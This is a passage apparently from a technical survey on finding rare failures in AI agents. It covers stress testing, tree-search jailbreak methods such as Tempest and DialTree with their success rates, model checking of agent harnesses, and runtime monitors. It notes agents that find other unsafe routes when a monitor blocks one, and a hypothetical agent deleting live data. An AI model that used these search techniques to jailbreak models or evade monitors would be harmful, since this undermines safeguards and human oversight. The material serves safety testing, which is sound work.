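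An optimiser then changes the disturbances to lower the robustness until it falls below zero. Simulated annealing, for instance, makes random changes and keeps those that lower the robustness. It sometimes keeps a change that raises it too, so that it doesn't get stuck at a point where every small change raises it. Unlike AST, these tools usually ignore how likely the disturbances are, so in the drone example they would stop once they found the violent gust.

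Robustness can mislead the optimiser when a requirement combines quantities on different scales. A car's engine speed varies by thousands of revolutions per minute and its road speed by tens of miles per hour, so the engine speed can dominate the result. Testers can rescale the quantities, but they may not know the ranges in advance. A requirement such as "never delete live data" is either true or false, so it gives the optimiser no direction unless the tester adds intermediate signs of danger, such as an open connection.

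*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compared eight falsification tools, giving each ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial. One requirement was that a car with an automatic gearbox stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random inputs did not break this requirement in any of the ten trials. A tool that uses GPT-5 to propose inputs broke it on the first simulation of every trial, probably because a language model can predict that a car goes fastest at full throttle without braking.

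Prior knowledge helped less with the requirement that the gearbox stay in fourth gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Under the same limits on the inputs, random search needed 48 simulations on average to break it, and the GPT-5 tool needed 161. The organisers found no overall winner. No tool broke the requirement that the pressure in a steam condenser stay within a narrow band. The condenser may always meet it, or the searches may have been too weak.

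### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

Lee and colleagues likewise could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible in the 82 two-aircraft situations where AST found none, or whether the search had missed one. A search can settle on the best path in one region and never explore another. An unsuccessful search also doesn't justify using the rule of three, because the search's runs are neither independent nor typical of ordinary use.

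Testers can measure how thoroughly a search has covered the possibilities, for example by the distance from each point on a grid of disturbances to the nearest one tested. This works for short runs with few disturbances, but if a disturbance can take ten values at each of 50 steps, the grid has 10^50 points. Corso and colleagues describe measuring coverage of states instead of disturbances, but many states may be unreachable, so coverage can stay low no matter how long testing continues. Testers can stop when coverage no longer grows, although they may have missed some failures.

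Tools that attach a statistical guarantee to their search can also be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the Part-X method estimated the share of possible inputs that would break each requirement. Under one set of input rules, it found violations of a requirement about the gaps between five cars in all ten trials, yet its 95 percent upper bound on the share of inputs that would break that requirement was zero.

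### One likely path and the total risk

Koren and colleagues note that no failing path can be more probable than the most likely one, so its probability is an upper bound for each of the others. This holds only if the search has found the true maximum, and the bound doesn't apply to the total probability of failure. In the drone example, the most likely collision path has a probability of 0.1 percent, but all collisions together have a probability of 0.41 percent, because the gusts can come in other orders and violent gusts add a little more.

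The most likely path can also come from a less common fault. Suppose one fault causes a failure along a single path with a probability of one in a million, and another causes failures along a million paths, each with a probability of one in a billion. AST should return the first, although the second causes a failure in one run in a thousand, a thousand times as often. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) describe AST as finding the mode, or highest point, of the distribution of failures.

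Keeping the ten best paths helps only if they differ in more than minor details. *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (Corso, 2021) instead approximates the whole distribution over failures. Testers can also use the failures a search has found to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling, then estimate the total probability of failure. That estimate will still miss any kind of failure the proposal distribution leaves out.

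All these probabilities come from the tester's model of the disturbances. Lee and colleagues' simulator left out the early warnings that ACAS X gives pilots about nearby traffic, so they thought sudden manoeuvres towards another aircraft were even rarer in reality than in the model. They also doubted that aircraft could reach one of the starting positions. An error in the model can change which path is the most likely, so engineers have to review each result before they redesign anything. Making ACAS X react earlier to sudden manoeuvres, for example, would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

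### Disturbing a language-model agent

Adaptive search also finds AI agent failures that fixed tests miss. *CART* (2026) reports that, in tests of agents that use tools, replaying stored prompts exposed almost no failures, while a search that adapted to earlier results found substantial failure rates in every model. As with other red-teaming, those rates don't show how common failures are in real use.

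AST's reward for likely paths is harder to apply to language model agents. In the aircraft tests, the system was predictable and all the randomness came from the simulated pilots. A language model also draws its own tokens at random, so any particular long run is extremely improbable. If the reward included token probabilities, a short run with a bizarre mistake would score higher than a long run with a common one.

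A tester could avoid this by counting only the probabilities of outside events and running the agent several times for each sequence of events. The search would then maximise

P(events) × P(failure | events)

Suppose the connection drops during the count in one run in 100, a colleague independently edits the configuration file in one run in 200, and the database agent deletes live data in 20 percent of runs where both happen. This combination contributes one failure per 100,000 runs. A stranger series of events that always makes the agent fail, but occurs once in ten million runs, contributes a hundredth as much. Estimating the failure rate for each combination takes a few dozen runs, so the tester would have to use most runs on the combinations that seem likely to contribute the most failures.

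## How do tree searches choose which conversations and agent runs to continue?

Suppose a tester plays the user and can choose among four messages at every turn. The possible conversations form a tree, where each node is the conversation so far and each edge is a possible next exchange (a message and the model's reply). After eight turns there are 4^8 = 65,536 full paths. Covering them all takes 87,380 exchanges, even if conversations with the same opening reuse those exchanges.

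Beam search keeps only the most promising nodes at each turn. If it keeps five and tries four messages from each, eight turns take 140 exchanges, with 4 in the first turn, 16 in the second and 20 in each of the other six. The number of exchanges therefore grows linearly with the length of the conversation, not exponentially.

In exchange, the search completes only 20 of the 65,536 paths. Suppose a single path leads to a failure, and the search has a 90 percent chance of keeping that path each time it prunes the tree. The search prunes six times before the last turn, so the path has a 0.9^6, or 53 percent, chance of surviving. In a 50-turn conversation, that chance would be 0.6 percent.

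The tree also contains only the messages that the tester, usually another language model, writes, and usually only one reply to each. If the tested model fails in one out of ten replies to the decisive message, a search that reaches that message and samples one reply misses the failure nine times out of ten. Because these searches don't keep the weights that make splitting unbiased, they produce examples of failures but no estimate of the failure probability.

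### Three search rules

Red-teamers use such trees to look for conversations in which a model breaks its safety rules. *Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) uses a beam search of up to five turns. At each turn, a second model writes several possible next messages for every conversation still in the search, and a judge scores each reply from 0 (safe) to 10 (a full violation). Tempest adds up the scores in each conversation, keeps the conversations with the highest totals and discards those that have shown no violation. A conversation with three replies that each score 3 therefore ranks above one with two safe replies followed by an 8.

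*Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) introduced DialTree, which uses trees to train the model that plays the tester. DialTree tries four messages at each node, for up to five turns. It removes malformed messages and conversations that have gone off topic, and if too many remain, it keeps a random subset. A finished conversation gets a reward of 1 if it contains a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, and training makes the rewarded messages more likely. The trained tester then follows a single conversation with each new model, so the computationally intensive tree search happens only during training.

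In smaller experiments on three models, training with trees raised the success rate by an average of 9.8 percentage points over training with separate conversations. Leaving out the format and topic filters lowered the success rate by 25 points. Conversations were most varied with four branches per node and less varied with eight. Success fell slightly when training conversations grew from five turns to seven, perhaps because a single reward at the end makes it hard to tell which turns mattered.

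Monte Carlo tree search, which adaptive stress testing also uses, never permanently discards a branch. The version in *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) continues one conversation to its end in each iteration. It chooses branches by the same rule as the aircraft tests, which adds a bonus for rarely visited branches to each branch's average reward. Suppose one branch has led to three failures in ten visits and another to none in two. With a bonus weight of 1, the first scores 0.3 + √(ln 12 / 10) = 0.80 and the second scores 0 + √(ln 12 / 2) = 1.11, so the search tries the second again.

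| | Tempest | DialTree (in training) | *MUSE* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | Several messages for every conversation it kept | Four messages for every conversation it kept | One path per iteration |
| Scoring | Every reply, from 0 to 10 | Finished conversations, 0 or 1 | Finished conversations, 0 or 1 |
| Pruning | Lowest totals | Malformed and off-topic branches, then a random selection | None |
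| Stopping | A score of 10, or five turns | A harmful reply, or five turns | A set number of iterations |

Scoring each conversation only after it ends is more reliable but takes more computation. As a compromise, *LLaVAShield* (2025), which tests models that also process images, continues for only a few more turns and uses the judge's score for the last reply.

### When a score discards the only path to a failure

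Suppose the database agent deletes live data only in conversations where it has already opened the configuration file. Opening the file is harmless, so a judge looking for violations scores that exchange 0. Another branch scores 2 for a careless remark that doesn't lead to a failure. A search that keeps only the higher-scoring branch discards the only route to the deletion and can't recover it by adding more turns.

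*Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a red-teaming experiment in which a judge's partial score predicted later success only weakly on one benchmark and hardly better than chance on another. Higher scores did not consistently mean a better chance of success.

This weakness is easier to study in mathematics problems, because a program can check the final answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, using models with 7 billion parameters. On an easier set of problems, when each method could finish one solution per problem, beam search with one type of scorer had a solve rate over 20 percentage points higher than repeated sampling. When each could finish 32, its solve rate was about 5 points lower, even though it had generated eight candidates for every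 partial solution it kept.

To find out why, the researchers completed each partial solution many times to see which could still reach the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of failed searches with a second type of scorer, the scorer had at some step discarded every partial solution that could. With the same scorer, the deficit at 32 solutions grew from 3 points on the easiest level of a harder problem set to 24 on the most difficult. Tree search may also do poorly at finding rare failures, since few paths lead to them, as with correct answers to difficult problems.

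Scores also tend to be less reliable early in a run. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) found that the score's correlation with the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Neither beam search nor Monte Carlo tree search did better than writing eight complete solutions and picking the one with the best final score, which took less compute. A tester can reduce the effect of unreliable early scores by keeping some branches at random, as DialTree does, or by reserving places for branches in different states, such as those where the configuration file is open.

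### How much does the ranking add?

A beam search could succeed because it ranks branches well or simply because it tries many. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) separated these explanations by including a search that chose its branches at random. The search kept four conversations and tried two messages from each over 12 turns, for a total of 96 replies. They compared it, using the same token budget, with Petri, an auditing tool in which a language model plays the user and decides when to go back and try something else. The table shows the highest judge score in each audit, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 18 kinds of unwanted behaviour.

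| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, ranked by a language model | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Beam search, ranked by a value probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Random choice alone produced well over half of the improvement over Petri.

A value probe is a linear formula that uses the tested model's activations to predict how high the judge's later scores will be. To train it, the researchers pass later scores back to earlier exchanges, reduced by 10 percent per turn. If the only violation comes at turn 4 and scores 1, the exchange at turn 3 gets a value of 0.9, turn 2 gets 0.81 and turn 1 gets 0.73. A harmless exchange can therefore rank highly if high scores tend to follow it, which is necessary in the configuration-file example.

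Training a probe takes examples of the behaviour, which are rare in a well-behaved model. Jao and Lampinen took examples from audits of the smallest model, and the resulting probes worked about as well on the two larger models as probes trained on those models' own audits. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, the probes raised the average from 0.68 with random choice to 0.79. A probe adds very little computation, whereas ranking by a language model took 288 extra calls per audit. Outside testers without access to activations can't use probes. The experiments covered conversations of 12 turns, not long agent runs.

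### Searching against a judge collects its mistakes

Taking the highest score in an audit also favours a search that judges more replies. Suppose a judge wrongly gives the top score for misbehaviour to one harmless reply in a hundred. A single conversation of 12 replies then has an 11 percent chance of containing at least one such error, and a search with 96 replies has a 62 percent chance, even if the model never misbehaves. A search that continues from high-scoring replies makes these errors more likely, because it keeps returning to whatever misled the judge.

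One precaution is to use a different judge for the final count of successes. DialTree trains its tester with one classifier but counts a success only if GPT-4o gives the reply its highest harmfulness score. Guo and colleagues had three people rate a sample of the replies, and the raters' scores agreed substantially with GPT-4o's.

Jao and Lampinen describe further checks. A tester can score transcripts again after removing the name of the behaviour, in case the judge's scores depend on the topic rather than on what the model did. The tester can also give the judge only the scenario, without the model's replies, which should produce a score near zero.

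### Success rates depend on the search budget

If one attempt at a request has a 20 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67 percent chance of at least one success. A red-teaming method can therefore look more than three times as good as another just because it is allowed more attempts.

Repeated attempts from scratch achieved most of Tempest's advantage over a single conversation. Tempest succeeded on 97 percent of 100 harmful requests to GPT-4, using about 48 queries per request. An earlier method called GOAT succeeded on 46.6 percent with one attempt of 6 queries, and on 87.9 percent with ten attempts totaling 60 queries. On Llama 3.1 70B, ten GOAT attempts succeeded on 91 percent, while Tempest succeeded on 92 percent with about 52 queries. Tempest's success rate on GPT-4 rose from 41 percent with one branch to 97 percent with five, but more branches also require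 more queries.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions from such success rates compare unlike quantities or rest on measurements of low validity. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured how much the conditions matter. They ran five red-teaming methods on 159 harmful requests, first with each method's original settings and up to 50 interactions with the tested model, then with at most 10 interactions, three retries per turn and no restarts. They also counted how many successes three different judges all confirmed. For GPT-5, the success rates in percent were:

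| Method | Original settings and judge | At most 10 interactions | Original settings, three judges agree | Both restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoA | 81.1 | 45.9 | 20.8 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 37.7 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 25.8 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 19.0 | 18.3 |

The smaller budget nearly halved XTeaming's success rate but barely changed Crescendo's. FITD lost little from the smaller budget, but it lost five-sixths of its successes when all three judges had to agree. With both restrictions, Crescendo moved from last place to second on GPT-5 and came first on the other three models.

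The lowest figures aren't necessarily the most accurate. If each judge independently recognises 90 percent of real violations, all three will recognise only 73 percent of them. As with other red-teaming results, none of these figures measures how often failures occur in ordinary use.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a search needs an explicit list of different strategies. Keeping everything else the same, they compared XTeaming's message generator, which followed a new strategy in each run, with Crescendo's, which followed the same strategy every time and varied only through random sampling. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, and XTeaming's caught up later, so the two ended at about the same rate. Any more elaborate search should therefore be compared with repeated sampling on the same budget.

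### Searching what the agent itself might do

The searches above vary what the tester writes. Lin and colleagues instead keep the request fixed and search the trajectories that the agent is reasonably likely to produce by itself. Since every long trajectory is improbable, their system, BOA, lowers its likelihood threshold as trajectories get longer. For a trajectory of n tokens the threshold is

threshold(n) = ε × average probability of the first n tokens

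Here the average is over trajectories that the agent generates and that have at least n tokens, and the tester chooses ε.

A few very likely trajectories can dominate this average and push the threshold above the probability of most ordinary trajectories. For the coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time, the average probability of a sequence of 100 tosses is (0.9² + 0.1²)^100, or about 2 × 10^(−9), but any particular sequence with the expected ten tails has a probability of about 8 × 10^(−15). If ε is one in a thousand, only sequences with seven tails or fewer pass, and these make up 21 percent of trials. With 1,000 tosses, practically no trial would pass. Averaging the logarithm of the probability would keep the threshold closer to ordinary trajectories.

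BOA searches a tree with two levels. The lower level covers one model response, where each node adds four tokens, with up to ten alternatives. BOA scores a node by letting the model continue from it five times, for 100 tokens each, and judging the results. It first covers many different openings and then concentrates on branches that look unsafe. The upper level links whole responses through the agent's tool calls. BOA executes a call, adds the result to the context and starts a new tree of responses from there. If it judged the text after every token, it would run out of time before the agent had finished a tool call. It also stores the trajectories it has judged so that it doesn't judge the same path twice.

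The researchers tested four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 72 prompts from an existing safety benchmark, with up to 600 seconds per prompt. They chose some prompts on which all four models had behaved safely at temperature 0, some on which none had, and some on which the models differed. On the prompts where all four had behaved safely, Llama 3.1 70B averaged a safety score of only 0.88, so BOA found unsafe trajectories that the single run at temperature 0 had missed.

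A search took two to six minutes on average, depending on the model. For most of the models, it used about as many tokens as 10 to 20 ordinary runs. The experiments compared BOA only with the single run at temperature 0, so they don't show whether 10 to 20 ordinary runs would have found the same failures.

### Why BOA's safety score is not a probability

Lin and colleagues define the safety score as the total probability of the safe trajectories above the threshold, divided by the total probability of all trajectories above it. But in their experiments they report the share of explored trajectories that the judge labels safe, which counts likely and unlikely trajectories equally. Suppose the database agent has one safe trajectory with a probability of 90 percent and nine unsafe ones with a probability of 1 percent each, and the remaining 1 percent lies below the threshold. If the search explores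 all ten, the reported score is 0.10, while the formal definition gives 0.90 / 0.99, or 0.91. If instead the likely trajectory is unsafe and the other nine are safe, the reported score is 0.90, even though the agent deletes data in at least 90 percent of runs.

The reported share also depends on which branches the search explores. BOA concentrates on branches that seem unsafe, so a longer search can lower the score even if the agent hasn't changed.

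Tool calls that the environment can't execute count as safe, which favours agents that make many mistakes. The researchers point out that Llama 3.1 8B benefited most from this rule and still had the lowest score. A tester who compares two agents with similar scores should still check how many safe trajectories were failed attempts.

Treating the environment as deterministic can also distort the score. Suppose the connection drops in 1 percent of the database agent's runs, and in 30 percent of those the agent reconnects to the live database and deletes records, so about three runs in a thousand fail this way. If the connection always holds in the test environment, BOA never reaches these failures, however long it searches. If it always drops there, the estimated failure rate would be 30 percent, even if the score weighted the agent's actions correctly.

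To cover both cases, the tester would have to add a branch for each possible response and multiply its weight by the probability of that response. The tester may be able to get the probability of a dropped connection from server logs, but would have to estimate the probability of a particular reply from a colleague or change to a live website. Each extra response would multiply the number of branches again.

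## How did model checking cope with exponentially many states?

A tree search can spend much of its budget on branches that reach the same state by different routes. Model checking avoids this by recognising repeated states and examining each one only once. *Model Checking*, a lecture by the field's founders Edmund Clarke, Allen Emerson and Joseph Sifakis, describes the basic procedure. A program takes a formal model of a system and determines whether it satisfies a precisely stated property. If it doesn't, the program returns a counterexample, an execution that shows how the property fails.

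Suppose the database agent's harness allows a delete command only after the user has approved it. A simple model records which database the agent is connected to (none, test or live) and which database the user's approval covers (none, test or live). At each step the agent can connect to the test copy, connect to the live database, get approval for the current database, or delete records. The property to check is that the agent never deletes live records using an approval given for the test copy.

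The checker finds every state reachable in one step from the start, then does the same from each new state. It soon returns a four-step counterexample: the agent connects to the test copy, gets approval, connects to the live database and deletes. If an engineer then changes the harness so that every new connection cancels the old approval, the checker finds only five reachable states, and the forbidden deletion is impossible from all of them. Checking these five states covers all of the roughly one million (4^10) sequences of ten actions, as well as runs of every other length.

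### State explosion

The number of states doesn't depend on how long a run lasts, but it grows exponentially with the number of components. A system of n components with k states each can have up to

k × k × … × k = k^n

states. Ten agents with five states each have about 9.8 million combined states, and twenty have about 95 trillion. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, modelled language-model agents that share locks, each of which lets only one agent at a time use a resource. Going from three agents and three locks to seven of each raised the number of states from 525 to 2.1 million.

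The first model checkers, in 1981, could handle a few thousand states. About ten years later, checkers that stored each state separately could handle roughly 100 million. Checking larger systems required methods that didn't list the states one by one.

### Storing sets of states as diagrams

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, represented whole sets of states with binary decision diagrams. Suppose a state consists of four yes/no values, and the set contains every state that satisfies

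(a and b) or (c and d)

Suppose a system has four true-or-false values, a, b, c and d, and we want the set of states where a and b are both true or c and d are both true. Seven of the 16 possible states belong to this set. A decision diagram represents the set by testing the values one after another and merging branches that would continue identically. It tests a first and, if a is true, tests b. If both are true, the state belongs to the set. Otherwise only c and d matter, so all the other branches lead to the same test of c. The diagram needs four tests in total.

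With 20 such pairs, the diagram needs 40 tests for about a trillion possible states. The checker can compute the successors of all the states in a set at once by operating on the diagrams, and it stops when no new states appear.

The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the tests. If it tests the first value of all 20 pairs before any of the second values, it needs a separate branch for each combination of true and false first values, and it grows to about 2.1 million tests.

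Burch and colleagues used the method on circuits that process instructions in stages. The largest had about 1.5 × 10^29 reachable states. For a smaller version with 8-bit registers, a diagram of 42,000 nodes described all possible transitions, and checking took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time. The diagrams grew only linearly with the number of bits, because little information passed from one bit position to the next. The researchers noted that the diagrams would quickly become unmanageable for a circuit that could multiply.

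### Skipping equivalent orders and interchangeable parts

Suppose ten agents each write a separate file, and no agent reads another's. They can finish in 10! = 3,628,800 different orders. If a state records which agents have finished, these orders pass through 2^10 = 1,024 states. Because every order produces the same files, partial-order reduction explores only one, which has 11 states including the start.

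A checker can skip one order of two actions only if the actions are independent, meaning that either order leads to the same state and neither action can prevent the other. The property being checked must also not depend on the order. If the checker can't establish that two actions are independent, it has to try both orders. Burch and colleagues point out that the method doesn't help with circuits whose parts all change state at the same time, since there are no alternative orders to skip.

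Symmetry reduction merges states that differ only in which of several identical components is in which state. For ten identical agents with five states each, the checker can record just the number of agents in each state, which reduces 9.8 million combinations to 1,001. The reduction is smaller if the agents differ. For example, if one has permission to delete records, the checker has to track that agent separately.

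### Abstraction refined by counterexamples

A checker can also leave out details and restore them only when they turn out to matter. Suppose a harness permits deletion only if the database's address matches the test copy's address. An address can be almost any text, so a full model would have a huge number of states. The checker starts with an abstraction that ignores the address and records only whether the agent is connected.

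In the abstract model, the agent can connect and delete live records. The checker cannot reproduce this counterexample in the detailed system, because the harness would block the command. It then adds to the abstract model whether the address matches the test copy, and checks again. The proof now succeeds, using two cases instead of all the possible addresses.

In counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, each fact added to the model can double the number of abstract states, so 20 facts can produce about a million. For programs with unlimited data, the refinement may never finish.

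### Searching with SAT solvers

Bounded model checking turns the search for a failure into a logic puzzle. If s(0), s(1) and so on are the successive states, there is a failure within k steps exactly when some choice of states satisfies

start(s(0)) and step(s(0), s(1)) and … and step(s(k − 1), s(k)) and [failure(s(0)) or … or failure(s(k))]

A program called a SAT solver then searches for values that make the formula true. For the original approval rule, no such values exist at k = 3, but at k = 4 the solver finds the counterexample. The formula grows only linearly with k. If each state has 1,000 bits, 100 steps add about 100,000 variables, plus those needed to describe the transitions, even though the system may have 2^1000 states. Modern solvers can often handle formulas of that size, but they fail on some much smaller ones.

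If the solver finds no solution, that rules out failures only within the first k steps. It also rules out later failures if every reachable state is at most k steps from the start, but engineers often don't know how far away the farthest one is.

IC3, an algorithm Aaron Bradley published in 2011, can prove a property for runs of any length without writing out all the steps. It searches for a rule that is true at the start, stays true after every step and excludes failure. In the repaired harness, one such rule is "any approval is for the current database". It is true at the start because there is no approval yet. It stays true because a new connection cancels any earlier approval and the user can approve deletion only in the current database.

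To find such a rule, IC3 picks a state from which a failure could follow and uses a SAT solver to check whether an earlier step could lead there. If not, it identifies the reason and excludes every state that the same reason rules out. It repeats this until the exclusions together form a rule that every step preserves. For some systems, this would take an impractical number of exclusions.

### Re-running real programs

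All these methods require a formal model, but VeriSoft, which Patrice Godefroid developed at Bell Labs in the 1990s, runs the actual program. It controls which process runs next and what input the program gets from its environment. After one run, it restarts the program, repeats the same choices up to some point and then makes a different one. It doesn't need to save or compare the program's states, and doing so would be difficult for a program that uses a lot of memory.

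The drawback is that VeriSoft can't recognise a state it has already visited. Without further reductions, such a search would need about a million runs to cover ten steps of the approval example, which has only five states. VeriSoft therefore uses partial-order reduction to skip equivalent orderings, and limits the length of each run.

A tester could use this method on an agent's harness by replacing the language model with a program that tries every possible tool call in turn. This would test the real code, so it could find mistakes that a simplified model of the code leaves out, but it would only work for short runs and a limited list of calls.

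### Estimating from sampled runs

Statistical model checking samples runs instead of covering every state. The earlier formula, which gave 18,445 runs for a margin of one percentage point, comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

The formula overestimates the number of runs needed for rare failures because it allows for the worst case, a probability of one half. To estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million failure to within 10 percent of its value, the formula gives about 184 trillion runs, while a calculation that takes the small probability into account gives about 384 million.

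Often the tester only needs to know whether the failure rate is acceptable. A sequential test reassesses the evidence after every run and stops once there is enough to decide. Suppose a rate of 1 percent is acceptable and 2 percent is not, and the tester tolerates a 5 percent chance of error in either case. The test then takes about 850 runs on average if the true rate is 1 percent, and about 680 if it is 2 percent.

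### What a language-model agent offers

The methods that cover every state without running the system depend on structure that circuits and protocols usually have. An agent's harness and environment often have this structure too, but the model's text mostly does not.

| Structure | In the model's text | In the harness and environment |
|---|---|---|
| Exact transition rules | Only inside a network with billions of parameters | In the harness's code and in a sandboxed database |
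| States that repeat | Almost none, since the context keeps growing | Many, such as the same files and open connections |
| Independent actions | Few, since the order of results changes the context | Many, such as edits to separate files |
| Precise properties | Difficult, as with "misled the user" | Often easy, as with "live records unchanged" |

The biggest obstacle to applying these methods to agents is that agent states rarely repeat. Software-repair runs of the same agent on the same task typically diverged within the first 1 percent, and after that their contexts are unlikely to match again. A run also can't return to one of its own earlier states unless the harness shortens the context. Even the order of harmless actions, such as reading two files, changes the context, so partial-order reduction would not strictly apply.

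*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) treats a model's text generation as a Markov chain, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. It notes that a checker can examine such a chain without first building all of it. But if each state contains all the text so far, the chain is a tree whose branches never merge. Building it gradually saves memory, but the number of possible states still grows exponentially.

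A logical formula for the exact behaviour would be no easier, because for a model with eight billion parameters it would have to encode billions of multiplications for every token. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. None showed model checking at the scale of realistic long tasks, which can involve hundreds of actions.

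### When a proof carries over to the agent

A tester can still leave the language model out and let the agent choose any available action at every step. The approval example does this, so its proof holds for any language model, prompt or temperature. In general, a proof that a failure is impossible also holds for the real system if the formal model allows everything the real agent and environment can do. If the formal model also allows behavior that the real system can't produce, the checker may return counterexamples that could never happen, but it won't miss a real failure.

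The guarantee holds only if the list of actions is complete. If the agent can also write a script that opens its own connection to the live database, the five-state proof no longer covers it. The method also gives no probabilities. The checker reports any harmful action the harness permits, whether the agent would take it in one run out of two or one in a billion.

*Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts a workflow graph from the software that runs an agent. To check an eight-node email-sorting workflow with SPIN, an established model checker, an engineer would have to write about 60 lines by hand. Dantas and colleagues report that the tool found structural defects in 27 percent of 18 workflows, and that 55 percent broke a rule about human approval. It checks graphs of up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. However, the workflow must be fixed in advance, and many agents decide what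 to do next as they go.

Xia and colleagues checked the rules that several agents use to coordinate. A language model wrote a protocol for each of 48 tasks, specifying who sends which messages and who takes which locks. A model checker explored every order of events, and the language model used any counterexample to repair the protocol. The checker also treated an agent's decisions, such as whether to approve a draft or request changes, as free choices. All 48 protocols passed after at most four repairs. The largest had 7.7 million states, and every check took less than a minute.

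In one task with seven agents, the checker found that a central agent could stop before another had finished revising its work, which left three more agents stuck. Ordinary test runs might never have produced that order of events.

When agents then carried out the tasks, they got stuck or looped in 14.1 percent of runs with verified protocols, compared with 31.1 percent with unverified ones. The remaining failures don't contradict the proofs, which showed that agents following the protocol couldn't block one another, but not that they would always make progress. The monitor rejected messages and locks outside the protocol but didn't force agents to take the steps in the right order. In a separate comparison, 8.8 percent of monitored runs deadlocked because agents departed from that order.

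### Reducing runs to a small Markov chain

To get a probability, researchers have to model what the agent tends to do. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) replaced the full state of a household agent with a few yes/no facts. For the rule that the agent must not leave the stove unattended for too long, the facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away longer than the limit. They then counted how often one combination of facts followed another. For example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on next in 31 of 184 cases.

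A program called PRISM uses these frequencies to calculate the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. It solves a set of equations instead of sampling runs, so calculating a probability of one in a trillion takes little more work than calculating one in ten. The earlier model of clean, contaminated and failed runs is a chain of this kind.

In tests with GPT-4o-mini, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6 percent of runs without the monitor and in 14.1 percent when the monitor warned it about predicted risks. Task completion also fell, from 59.4 to 47.7 percent. The chains were therefore accurate enough to give useful warnings, but measuring a rare failure requires more accuracy. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 recorded runs for the household tasks, but calculated that guaranteeing the predicted probability to within ten percentage points, at 95 percent confidence, would take between 530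 and 100,000.

Transitions that never occurred in the recorded runs are a particular problem, because their estimated probabilities come from a chosen rule and not from evidence about the agent. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns the abstract states automatically from logs and gives every unobserved transition a probability of zero, so an unseen failure is impossible in the model. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead adds one to every transition count. In a chain with five intermediate states, 1,000 visits to a state without a failure would then give an estimated failure probability of 1 in 1,007 per visit, even if the true value were one in a billion.

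*TriCEGAR* also leaves the choice of tools open, so the failure probability in its model varies with the tools chosen. The prototype computes the lowest probability, which corresponds to the best possible choices, but a tester who wants an upper limit would need the highest.

A chain can fit short runs and still be wrong about long ones. Suppose one run in ten contains the mistaken note that the live database is the test copy. In those runs the agent deletes data with a probability of 50 percent at each step, and in the others it never does. A chain that leaves out the note, fitted to 20-step runs, has an average failure probability of about 0.55 percent per step. It predicts a failure rate of about 10 percent after 20 steps and 67 percent after 200, but the true rate is about 10 percent in both cases. Leaving out an open connection instead makes the risk memoryless, so the chain underestimates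 it in long runs, as in the earlier example of two rare events in sequence.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* tests whether the last two states predict the next one better than the last state alone. On artificial data, the method accepted all 30 sets of runs that had one step of memory and rejected all 15 that had two. Checking only whether the Markov chain reproduced the time to success would have caught none of the 15. The method has not yet been tried on raw runs from agent benchmarks. Because it compares only one step of memory with two, it could also miss the effect of a note written fifty steps earlier.

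The statistical guarantees don't cover errors from leaving out something that matters. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that theirs limits only the error from having too few runs.

### Stating the property correctly

A proof is also worthless if the formal property doesn't match what people want, and a checker could verify the wrong property without revealing the mismatch. Language models can translate requirements into formal notation, but Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark of planning problems on which GPT-4o wrote valid notation 96.1 percent of the time and captured the intended meaning only 24.8 percent of the time. The best specially trained model captured the meaning 34.2 percent of the time.

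Forbidding individual actions may not be enough either. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions by customer-service agents, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both correctly and safely. When the monitor blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another.

Checking some properties depends on a detector that makes mistakes, such as one that looks for personal data in outgoing messages. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) computes upper bounds on the chance that a policy is broken, and these bounds hold however the mistakes are correlated. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 percent of the messages that contain personal data, and a leak requires both to miss the same one. If their mistakes were independent, one such message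 in 10,000 would get through. Without that assumption, the bound is one in 100, because both detectors may miss the same messages.
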